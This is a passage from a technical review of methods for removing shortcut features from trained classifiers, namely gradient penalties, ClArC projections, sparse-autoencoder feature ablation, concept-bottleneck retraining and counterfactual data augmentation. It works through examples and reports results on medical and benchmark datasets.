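In the tag example, this makes a small penalty imply a small dependence on the tag. If the gradient never exceeds $\delta$ as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, adding the tag can't change the probability by more than $\delta$. A rise from 0.007 to 0.993 therefore requires a gradient of at least 0.986 somewhere on the way. Ghitu and colleagues publish a slightly looser bound. Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies little curvature, which isn't true in general, but the argument above doesn't need that assumption.

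The guarantee covers only changes up to $\epsilon$. The network with two hidden neurons is flat up to 0.4, so checking changes of up to 0.3 in either direction from each X-ray would not reveal the shortcut. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to reach from an image with the tag to one without it.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a realistic network, so R4 has three variants that estimate it. One tries random changes and keeps the worst. Another searches for a bad change step by step, as an attacker would. Both can miss the true maximum. The third calculates an upper bound on every gradient in the neighbourhood, so it can't miss the maximum, but the bound may be far too high.

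Ghitu and colleagues compared these with the 2017 penalty and with IBP-Ex, a 2023 method that limits how much the output itself can change when the masked pixels change. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Data | Ordinary | 2017 penalty | IBP-Ex plus 2017 penalty | R4, random | R4, search | R4, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with grey squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
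| Skin images with added squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Skin photographs with patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plants on a telltale background | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Film reviews with planted names | 0.1 | 64.7 | not tested | 74.0 | 83.0 | not tested |

The bound variant did best on three of the four collections where it ran. On the skin photographs, it led IBP-Ex by 0.6 points, but its results varied by about 9 points between runs. The groups there again include no cancers with patches. The gradient penalty from 2017 helped on every collection where it was tested, a more favourable result than Rieger and colleagues reported, but on the skin photographs it lowered average group accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as to the patches, which is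 another way a network can produce a clean explanation without learning the right features.

Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples are enough for R4. As masks were removed from the digits, the 2017 penalty and IBP-Ex quickly got worse, but the bound variant was unaffected until none were left. The skin images with added squares needed more masks. Badly drawn masks did more harm than missing ones, especially when they were so large that they also suppressed the feature the network should use. A developer with a limited budget should therefore mark fewer images, but carefully.

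The comparison with older methods depends on weight decay. The older methods got worse in runs where the researchers had reduced weight decay along with the number of masks. In the researchers' first test, which left weight decay unchanged, the methods that used it scored about the same however few masks they had. On the digits, changing the weight decay hurt the older methods far more than removing masks did.

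Ghitu and colleagues suspect that in much earlier work, weight decay either provided most of the protection against shortcuts or was essential to it. If so, some of the success credited to penalising explanations came from weight decay, which has nothing to do with explanations. The bound variant is the clearest exception, since on the digits it used no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

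That variant's accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, and such bounds tend to become useless for large networks. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, they reported only the random and search variants. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet pictures with masks for spurious regions, then compared how strongly noise on the core and spurious regions affected its predictions. The score for relying on the core regions was 48.5 with ordinary training, 51.6 with the 2017 penalty and 68.5 with the search variant, which matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training.

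No version of the penalty helps with a shortcut outside the mask. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when images contain several shortcuts, suppressing one can make a network rely more on the others. A mask also can't isolate a property that occupies the same region as the intended feature, such as the size of the optic disc. This is one reason other researchers instead penalise sensitivity along a concept direction inside the network.

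### When the penalty has to guess

A mask identifies the shortcut feature to penalise. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties applied without that information. They started with linear models, where a feature's weight is also its gradient, so penalising the weights amounts to penalising the explanation. The gradient is also the same for every input, so a linear model cannot have a small gradient at the training points and still change sharply between them.

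The models have three kinds of input: known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. Known concepts are features that an expert has confirmed as real causes of the outcome. Unknown concepts are real causes that nobody has listed, and they are mixed with the shortcuts. Most of the penalties shrink the weights of everything except the known concepts.

Penalising a model's explanations during training works if the shortcut contains only information that the known concepts also contain. The model can then rely on those concepts instead without losing information, and in simulations all the penalties brought the shortcut's influence close to zero. The approach fails when the shortcut overlaps with the unknown concepts.

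Suppose two signs of disease that nobody has listed each add 1 point to the correct score, and a shortcut feature, a tag, always equals their sum in the training data. A model can produce the correct score by giving each sign a weight of 1 or by giving only the tag a weight of 1. An L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights, is 2 for the signs and 1 for the tag, so it favours the shortcut. The usual alternative, L2, adds up the squares of the weights and spreads the model's reliance over all three features, including the tag.

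In the simulations, L1 penalties, L2 penalties and a combination of them also *increased* the model's dependence on the shortcut when it was correlated with unknown concepts. They failed too when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the answer, much like a tag that matches the diagnosis 98% of the time.

One penalty succeeded in every simulation. It shrinks each weight according to an estimate of how much the feature affects the outcome. But the researchers supplied those estimates themselves, 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which practically identified the shortcut in advance, as a good mask does. With poor estimates, the penalty can suppress real causes and keep the shortcut.

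Results on less artificial data depended on the same correlations. With coloured digits, a suitable penalty removed most of the model's reliance on colour. With pairs of sentences, where negation words predicted the label "contradicts", a penalty strong enough to suppress the negation words also made the model worse at the task. With intensive care records, the model had to predict length of stay, and the researchers added ten shortcut variables derived from it. These shortcuts were difficult to remove.

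The penalties stopped working once a small neural network replaced the linear model, even when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts. Hong and colleagues suggest that the extra layers weaken the effect. This could happen because they penalised the weights of the first layer. In many networks, halving all the weights into a neuron and doubling the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so the penalty can shrink while the network relies on the shortcut as much as before.

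## Can a shortcut be cut out of a trained network?

Developers who penalise explanations retrain the network so that it learns a different rule. They could instead look for the part of the trained network that represents the tag and disable it, which takes little or no training. This also requires no mask, so it could work on a shortcut with no fixed place in the picture, such as a colour tint. But if that part of the network also represents other features, disabling it could remove information the classifier needs.

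### Projecting out a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a family of such methods under the name Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The simplest is projective ClArC (P-ClArC). It starts from a concept direction for the tag, fitted at one layer and scaled to length 1. Call this direction $v$. Whenever the network processes an image, P-ClArC replaces that layer's activations $a$ with

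$$h(a) = (I - vv^{\top})\,a + vv^{\top} z ,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of images without the tag. The first term removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$. The second puts back the amount that an average untagged image has. No weights change anywhere else in the network.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, one that responds to lung disease and one that responds to the tag. A tagged X-ray of a sick patient gives $a = (3, 4)$, and the average for untagged X-rays is $z = (1, 1)$. If the fitted direction is $v = (0, 1)$, which points along the tag neuron, the result is $(3, 1)$. The disease signal stays at 3, and the tag signal drops from 4 to the untagged average of 1.

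Now suppose the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which could happen if most of the tagged images used to fit it also showed disease. The activation $(3, 4)$ is exactly $5v$, so the first term removes all of it. The second term adds back $1.4v$, which gives $(0.84, 1.12)$. The tag signal is close to normal again, but the disease signal has fallen from 3 to 0.84. The edit also weakens the disease signal in an untagged X-ray with the same disease, changing its activation from $(3, 1)$ to $(2.28, 0.04)$.

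Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$, and their examples show how it can fail. In ImageNet's "stole" class, every picture with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no direction fitted to these pictures could separate the corners from the stole. P-ClArC reduced the influence of the corners when applied at an early layer, but at a later layer it mainly reduced the influence of the stole, which the network was supposed to recognise.

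Testing can also make the edit look more effective than it is. Anders and colleagues had a skin classifier that associated coloured patches with harmless moles. They added the patch direction $v$ to its activations, as if every photograph contained a patch. At one fairly early layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96. But projecting out $v$ cancels any amount of $v$ that has just been added, whether or not $v$ has anything to do with patches, so this recovery alone doesn't show that the shortcut is gone. The researchers recognised this and also examined heatmaps. At that same layer, the direction partly tracked the mole itself, and the edit often made the classifier rely less on the mole. At a later layer, the direction tracked the patches much more precisely.

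P-ClArC worked less well on a classifier that labelled faces as male or female. The classifier treated shirt collars as a sign of a man. Few women in the collection wore collars, so the researchers fitted the collar direction on photographs of men, and the direction seems to have captured uncovered ears as well. P-ClArC reduced the collar's influence in photographs of men, but not reliably in photographs of women, although women in collars are the people this shortcut harms. In one photograph of a woman, the collar's influence grew. The classifier's overall accuracy also fell.

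P-ClArC removes the tag without further training, so the network cannot learn a better rule. Anders and colleagues therefore describe it as suppressing a shortcut rather than unlearning it, and do not expect it to improve generalisation. Their other method, augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), trains the network further with the tag added to examples of every class, either in the pixels or along $v$, so that the tag no longer predicts the label.

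They tried the pixel version on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it by adding each shortcut to every validation image. The method helped considerably with a jigsaw pattern and with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. With the jigsaw pattern, accuracy recovered to about 50%, whereas it collapsed after ordinary further training. The method made almost no difference for a watermark on garbage trucks, which had hardly affected the original network.

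### Penalising the direction, or editing only when needed

Two later members of the family, both from 2024, try to fix these weaknesses. RR-ClArC applies the idea behind Right for the Right Reasons inside the network. It fine-tunes the network with an extra term in the loss,

$$\lambda \,\big(\nabla_{a} f(a) \cdot v\big)^2 ,$$

which is the squared sensitivity of the score to movement along $v$. Someone still has to record which images carry the tag, but not where it is. And because the weights can change, the network can learn to rely more on the lungs.

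A tilted direction can make this penalty fail too. For example, the score 1 × lesion + 3 × tag has gradient $(1, 3)$. With $v = (0, 1)$, the sensitivity is 3, and it reaches zero only if the network stops using the tag. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a gradient of $(4, -3)$ also gives zero, because 4 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.8. That network would treat the tag as strong evidence of health. Training need not end there, but the penalty would not prevent it. RR-ClArC also has the flat-gradient problem of the pixel penalties.

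Reactive P-ClArC applies the projection only under a condition, for example when the direction indicates that the image contains the tag. In the tilted example, the untagged X-ray would stay at $(3, 1)$, but the tagged one would still become $(0.84, 1.12)$. This version therefore protects only patients whose X-rays have no tag.

### Results on four medical datasets

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues tested these methods as the removal step of Reveal2Revise. They again ranked the images in each dataset along a concept direction to find those that contained a shortcut.

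Directions usually ranked the images better than the best single neuron did. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, a direction in one layer of the image network VGG16 had an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for a neuron, where 1 means that every image with a pacemaker is ranked ahead of every image without one. A neuron sometimes did better, as in the last block of another network, ResNet50, where a single neuron scored 0.95 and the direction 0.77.

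The pipeline can also make masks for the pixel penalties of the previous section. It computes a heatmap for the direction's score, which shows where in the image the network detects the feature, and converts the bright area into a mask. Pahde and colleagues tested these masks on a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. The masks covered only the border and overlapped the true region by at most 16%, but penalising VGG16 with them gave 73% accuracy on images with the circle, the same as with exact masks. In ResNet50, the automatic masks gave 43% and the exact ones 51%.

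To measure the repairs, the researchers planted a feature in one class of each dataset:

- a black circle on 20% of the melanomas in a collection of 25,331 skin images
- a timestamp on 10% of the diseased cases among 10,662 images of the digestive tract
- extra brightness on 10% of the enlarged hearts among 28,878 chest X-rays
- a burst of constant signal in half of the recordings of one heart condition, among 21,837 electrocardiograms

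They then tested each network twice, once on clean data and once with the feature added to examples of every class. VGG16 and ResNet50 are older designs that scan an image with small filters. The third network was a vision transformer, a more recent design that cuts the image into patches and lets them exchange information. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, then on images with the feature:

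| Network and images | Original | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 85 / 25 | 82 / 64 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16, digestive tract | 97 / 67 | 96 / 95 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16, chest | 83 / 53 | 83 / 82 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, skin | 87 / 28 | 86 / 76 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50, digestive tract | 97 / 62 | 97 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
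| ResNet50, chest | 81 / 44 | 82 / 79 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| Vision transformer, skin | 81 / 27 | 81 / 31 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
| Vision transformer, digestive tract | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Vision transformer, chest | 80 / 25 | 80 / 31 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

In the two older networks, all the methods greatly reduced the harm from the planted feature. RR-ClArC did best, probably because it lets the network adapt. On the digestive tract and chest images, it nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between the two tests. On the skin images, the circle still lowered the repaired networks' accuracy by 10 to 18 points. Plain P-ClArC reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. The reactive version avoided almost all of that loss but, as the worked example suggests, did no better than the plain version on images with the circle.

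In the vision transformer, the ClArC methods hardly worked. Pahde and colleagues say in their summary that they successfully mitigated the biases in all three kinds of network, but this overstates the transformer results. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity along $v$ from 1.47, 0.45 and 0.38 to 0.00 on the three image datasets. Accuracy on images with the feature rose by only 4, 0 and 6 points, so a developer who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the shortcut was gone.

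A direction fitted in the network's last layer separated images with and without the planted features almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.97. But a feature can also affect the network's answer through directions other than the one used to detect it. Some older methods for erasing concepts therefore repeat the projection, removing one direction after another until the concept can't be recovered. The transformer's remaining dependence on the features may have run through such other directions, though nobody tested this. Penalising gradients on the pixels worked better, raising accuracy on images with the feature to 59% for skin and 54% for the digestive tract, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 points and 1 point respectively.

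With the electrocardiograms, the repairs worked but the sensitivity measure didn't show it, the opposite of what happened with the transformer. When every test recording contained the planted signal, the original network wrongly reported the heart condition in 43% of the recordings without that condition. RR-ClArC cut this to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, without lowering overall accuracy. But the sensitivity measure for these networks, which is based on TCAV and should be near zero after a repair, rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.09 with RR-ClArC and 0.10 with P-ClArC.

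All these accuracy tests used planted features. Pahde and colleagues also found networks relying on real ones, including rulers, coloured patches and the tubes that doctors insert during an examination, but they did not report accuracy before and after removing them. Real features may be harder to remove because they vary in appearance and may be correlated with signs of disease.

### Switching off features that people can read

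To fit a direction, someone must first name the shortcut. Another approach is to list the features a network uses, show them to people, and switch off those they judge irrelevant to the task.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small text classifiers that each used 30 learned features to make decisions. Each feature responded to phrases of two to four words. The researchers drew the phrases that activated each feature as a word cloud, with the most strongly activating phrases largest. Ten online workers then said which class, if any, each word cloud fitted.

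If $f$ is the list of feature values, $W$ the weights that connect them to the classes and $b$ a constant, the edited classifier computes

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big).$$

The table $Q$ starts with a 1 for every connection, and setting a feature's column to 0 switches that feature off. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers then retrained the remaining connections on the original data.

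The workers' choices reduced bias in a classifier of professional biographies but increased it in abuse detection on two collections of online comments, possibly because a single feature can respond to both relevant and irrelevant words. Someone who sees insults in a feature's word cloud will probably keep the feature, even if half the phrases also mention women. Once other features are removed, the classifier may rely more on this mixed one.

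Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of mixed features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used them in a method called SHIFT. An autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as

$$a = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ says how active it is. For any one input, most of the $f_i$ are 0. The constant $b$ is the same for every input. The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which was 1 to 15% of the variation in this case.

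Switching off feature $i$ means setting $f_i$ to 0, which subtracts $f_i v_i$ from the activations. This resembles P-ClArC, but finding the direction doesn't require examples labelled with the shortcut, and the edit is reactive because it changes nothing when the feature is inactive. However, any trace of the shortcut in $\varepsilon$ stays in the network.

The test used biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues used an approximation based on integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance depended on each sparse feature. They selected the 67 features that mattered most, which they call a circuit. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words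 it made more likely, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession and switched them off.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched a prediction based on gender alone, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
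| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 sparse features switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues had planned to apply the same procedure to single neurons, but they could interpret almost none of the neurons in this model. Instead, they used labels from the balanced data, which SHIFT does not use, to choose the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender dependence. Even with this advantage, the result was far worse than SHIFT's. When they used the labels to choose sparse features, overall accuracy matched that of SHIFT, which relies on human judgement to choose them, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower.

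Retraining the classifier with most of its gender features switched off raised worst-group accuracy from 76% to 89%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data. This worked even though the retraining used the original biographies, in which gender always predicted the profession. Without those features, the words about the job were apparently easier to learn than gender.

This is probably the best evidence that people can remove a shortcut by reading a network's features, but it was a favourable case. Although the method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset and knew what to look for. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of words, while a scanner's noise or the size of an optic disc might be harder to recognise, even if an autoencoder gave it its own feature.

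### Scoring the autoencoders

SHIFT can work only as well as the autoencoder separates concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into a test of autoencoders, known as the *spurious correlation removal* score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the features are switched off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the edit recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut. In the table above, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neurons score 0.44.

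The score would also be 0.86 for the sparse features chosen with balanced labels, although their worst-group accuracy was 62.9% and SHIFT's was 76.0%. The score depends on average accuracy, so it can't distinguish a repair that helps every group from one that leaves a group with low accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the test by replacing the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it five texts that strongly activated a feature and five words the feature promoted, and had it rate how closely the feature related to each concept. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also tended to miss real connections. A faster version uses no judge and picks the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to predict the shortcut. This version tests whether someone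 who already has labels for the shortcut could remove it, which is an easier task than the one SHIFT was designed for.

Two newer autoencoder designs, TopK and JumpReLU, scored clearly higher than the standard one. A single newer autoencoder could do well, whereas the original SHIFT experiment had used many throughout the model. It is still unclear how many features to switch off. Karvonen and colleagues raised the number until differences between autoencoders appeared, and found that larger models needed more features switched off.

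The score was still in use in 2026 as part of the SAEBench benchmarks. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used it to test a change in how autoencoders are trained. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. In standard training, the two directions can diverge, and features whose directions diverge tend to be hard to interpret. Aligned training forces the inner product of the two directions to be exactly 1.

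On Pythia 160M, autoencoders trained this way scored higher than standard ones at every setting. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard autoencoders scored slightly higher with up to about 110 features active at once, and aligned ones scored higher by a growing margin above that. The Gemma result is evidence against Brzozowski and Chung's own suggestion that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective, because an autoencoder with more active features is less selective. They leave open whether the benefit holds for larger models, and both models tested are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

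Two standard autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points often learn different features. Someone who edits networks this way and has spent days judging the features of one autoencoder therefore can't rely on those judgements for the other. Aligned training made the features more consistent between runs, but not identical.

### When a removed concept remains

A *concept bottleneck model* has readable features built in. The first part of the network scores each image on a list of concepts, and a simple final layer, usually linear, computes the answer from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a lesion can correct that score, and the diagnosis may change. The correction applies only to that image, so the model will make the same kind of mistake again, whereas removing a concept from the list applies to every image.

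This looks like the easiest case for cutting out a shortcut, since the tag may be an item on the list. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explains why deleting it may not be enough. Suppose the final layer computes

$$1 \times \text{lesion} + 3 \times \text{tag} + 2 \times \text{bright film}$$

and predicts "sick" above 2. Suppose also that a white tag raises the "bright film" score by 0.5. After an expert deletes the tag concept, a tag still adds 1 point through the brightness of the film, as much as a lesion does. The deletion also leaves the model unable to do its job. On an otherwise dark film, a lesion and a tag together now give a score of exactly 2, so the model calls every such patient healthy.

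The paper's remedy, CBDebug, retrains the whole model after the deletion. It first uses the old model's scores for the deleted concept to estimate how strongly each training image contains it. It then gives the images weights that break the link between the concept and the label. To find these weights, it makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled and trains a small classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a pair of concept score and label comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of image $i$ is

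$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i} .$$

In the 1,000 X-rays from the two hospitals, 49% show a sick patient and have a tag, and 1% show a sick patient and have no tag. After shuffling, each combination would make up about 25%. With a perfect $\eta$, a sick patient with a tag gets a weight of 25/49, or about 0.51, and one without a tag gets 25. The 490 sick patients with a tag and the 10 without one then have a total weight of 250 per group, and the tag no longer predicts the disease.

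Training is unstable when ten images have so much influence, so CBDebug also alters some of the images that fit the shortcut. For example, it adds a picture of bamboo to a photo of a water bird on water.

The paper tested this on two kinds of bottleneck model, one whose concepts are typical image patches and one whose concepts are short text descriptions. CBDebug outperformed earlier retraining methods and raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model. However, the method depends on the original model detecting the unwanted concept well. If its "tag" score also responds to lesions, the weights will partly break the link between lesions and disease. The expert also judges each concept for the whole task, so a concept that is a shortcut for one class but a real sign of another must be kept or removed for both.

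## Can explanations be turned into better training data?

CBDebug gives each untagged X-ray of a sick patient a weight of 25 because there are only ten of them. A developer who knows that the classifier relies on the tag could instead make more of these images by removing the tag from other X-rays of sick patients and keeping the label "sick". The developer could also add tags to X-rays of healthy patients. With enough such images, the tag would no longer predict the diagnosis.

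### Changing the part that a person marks

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a system that turns people's corrections of explanations into training data. CAIPI repeatedly picks an example and shows a person the model's prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. CAIPI then makes copies of the example with that part altered, adds them to the training data with the same label, and retrains the model.

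For a tagged X-ray of a sick patient, the copies might have random pixels in place of the tag. CAIPI can also fill the marked part with whatever appears there in another example of the same class, but that would hardly help here, since 98% of the sick patients' X-rays have a tag to copy.

In a linear model, the scores of two copies that differ only in the tag differ by the tag's weight, so they can be equal only if that weight is zero. Training on both copies therefore pushes the model in the same direction as a penalty on its explanations. It has an advantage over a gradient penalty because the network must also classify the copy without the tag correctly. A network can satisfy a gradient penalty with an output that is flat at the training images but steep between them.

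Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with a small square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training image. More copies raised accuracy slightly above the 85% achieved with a gradient penalty.

A program, rather than a person, made these corrections by using the squares' known locations to randomise the squares in every image. The 17 students in the accompanying user study judged only whether a model had learned the right rule. In another simulated test, altered copies steered one kind of linear classifier towards the chosen rule but had little effect on a second kind, which was less suited to rules that depend on a few pixels. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting*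 (2020) kept the strategy as an option that works with any type of model.

### Painting patches out and pasting them in

In the data used to train Rieger and colleagues' skin cancer network, only harmless lesions had coloured patches, but the network was never tested on a cancer with a patch. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that test on the same kind of network. The researchers pasted patches into 361 photographs of cancers, leaving out cases where the patch covered the lesion. They also removed patches from photographs of harmless lesions with an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content, in this case skin.

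They then painted the patches out of the training images as well and trained the classifier again. The table gives the share of test images that each version classified correctly:

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers without a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Cancers with a patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Harmless lesions with their patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
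| Harmless lesions with the patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |

The first column shows that checking in only one direction can mislead. Removing patches from images of harmless lesions changed only about a fifth of the predictions, so the classifier seemed to rely mostly on the lesions. But adding patches to images of cancers switched the prediction to "harmless" for 69.5% of them. As a control, the researchers painted skin over the places where they had pasted the patches, and the predictions barely changed, so the patches themselves caused the errors.

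Retraining greatly reduced the problem, but a patch still changed the prediction for a third of the cancers, even though the retrained classifier had learned from images without patches. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches had become so unfamiliar that the predictions were unreliable. If so, removing a shortcut from the training data works less well than including it in both classes, which would show the network patches beside cancers. Nauta and colleagues did not test this by pasting patches onto the cancers in the training set.

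Earlier researchers had already identified the patches, and this work did not use an explanation method to find them. The approach also works only if a program can find and cut out the feature.

### Letting the classifier choose the edit

Some shortcuts, such as an object's size, can't be cut out of an image because they aren't confined to one region. Toxicologists count ovarian follicles, the small structures that contain egg cells, in rat tissue and judge their maturity by the layers of cells inside. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) examined a network that did this work accurately. Its heatmaps didn't highlight the expected cell layers, but they didn't show what the network was using either. Counterfactuals for a second classifier, trained on masked images of the follicles, were clearer, because the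 generator enlarged immature follicles to turn them into growing ones.

Nobody can paint out a follicle's size, but the counterfactual has already changed it. *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) therefore uses counterfactuals as training examples. The researchers call the classifier under repair the *student* and whoever judges the edits the *teacher*. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed the method further. On the X-rays, their version would run as follows:

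1. A counterfactual generator takes a tagged X-ray of a sick patient and edits it until the student predicts "healthy".
2. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the patient in the edited one is still sick.
3. If so, the edit is a *false counterfactual*: the tag has gone but the disease remains. The developer adds it to the training data under the old label, "sick".
4. If the disease has gone, the edit is a *true counterfactual*, and the developer discards it. (The 2023 version added these too, under the new label.)
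5. The developer repeats this for the other images and retrains the student on the enlarged data.

This fills the rare groups because flipping a prediction requires changing the tag. In the classifier that computes 3 × tag + 1 × lesion, removing only the lesion from a tagged X-ray doesn't flip the prediction, so the edit has to remove the tag. If the lesion stays, the result is an untagged X-ray of a sick patient, of which there were only ten, while removing both produces an untagged X-ray of a healthy patient, of which there were already 490. An untagged X-ray of a healthy patient scores 0, and no edit can flip it without adding a tag.

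Suppose the generator makes one edit to each of the 980 X-rays that fit the pattern. If half of the edits leave the lungs unchanged, each rare group grows from 10 images to 255, and the tag then matches the diagnosis in 66% of the images instead of 98%. If all of the edits leave the lungs unchanged, the tag matches the diagnosis in about half of the images. The teacher has to recognise the disease but doesn't need any information about the tag, and nobody has to record which images have one.

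Choosing when to stop is harder, because the validation images contain the same tags. The researchers use *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals. In a 2023 experiment on hair colour, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on unbiased test images, while validation accuracy fell. But it depends on the generator, because one that always removed the tag and the lesion together would give a feedback accuracy of 100% however much the student relied on the tag.

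### Results on five datasets

In 2025, Bender and colleagues measured average group accuracy before and after CFKD. The first four tasks had 1,000 images each and a correlation as strong as the one in the X-ray example.

| Task | Shortcut feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% |
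| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% |

These are accuracies on real, held-out images (or, for the squares, freshly drawn ones), so CFKD did more than change the explanations. The size of the follicle gain is uncertain, because Delzer and Bender report the same final accuracy but a starting point of 72.5%, which would cut the gain from 18 points to about 11. They also report that worst-group accuracy on the tissue samples rose from 9.2% to only 45.9%. In a variant where only one of the four groups was rare, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

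CFKD also worked on the squares and the watermarks when the training data had no examples from the rare groups. Its generator has to produce the missing combination of class and feature. For watermarks, it can do this by learning about them from one class and applying them to the other.

The choice of generator made an enormous difference:

| Task | Original network | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
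|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

Only SCE, which comes from the same research group, helped on all three tasks. ACE matched it on the watermark, which covers few pixels, but didn't help with the squares' background, which covers nearly the whole picture. Bender and colleagues explain that the other generators can be biased towards small features, fail to flip the classifier's prediction, or keep producing the same edit. On the tissue samples, these generators either didn't help or made the network worse.

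Most of these experiments used an *oracle* as the teacher, another network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. A developer with such data would train on it directly, as the 2023 paper acknowledges, so the oracle stands in for a human expert. On the squares, with a weaker correlation, the researchers compared the oracle with other teachers. The oracle did best, but a human also improved the student, as did a program that checked whether the edit fell in the right region. A teacher that answered at random reduced the student to guessing, which rules out the extra images alone as the cause of the improvement.

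The human result is encouraging, but it comes from the easy task of judging a square's brightness. In the 2023 follicle study, the researchers themselves gave feedback on 300 counterfactuals. They reported only that later counterfactuals changed the follicles' cell layers instead of their size.

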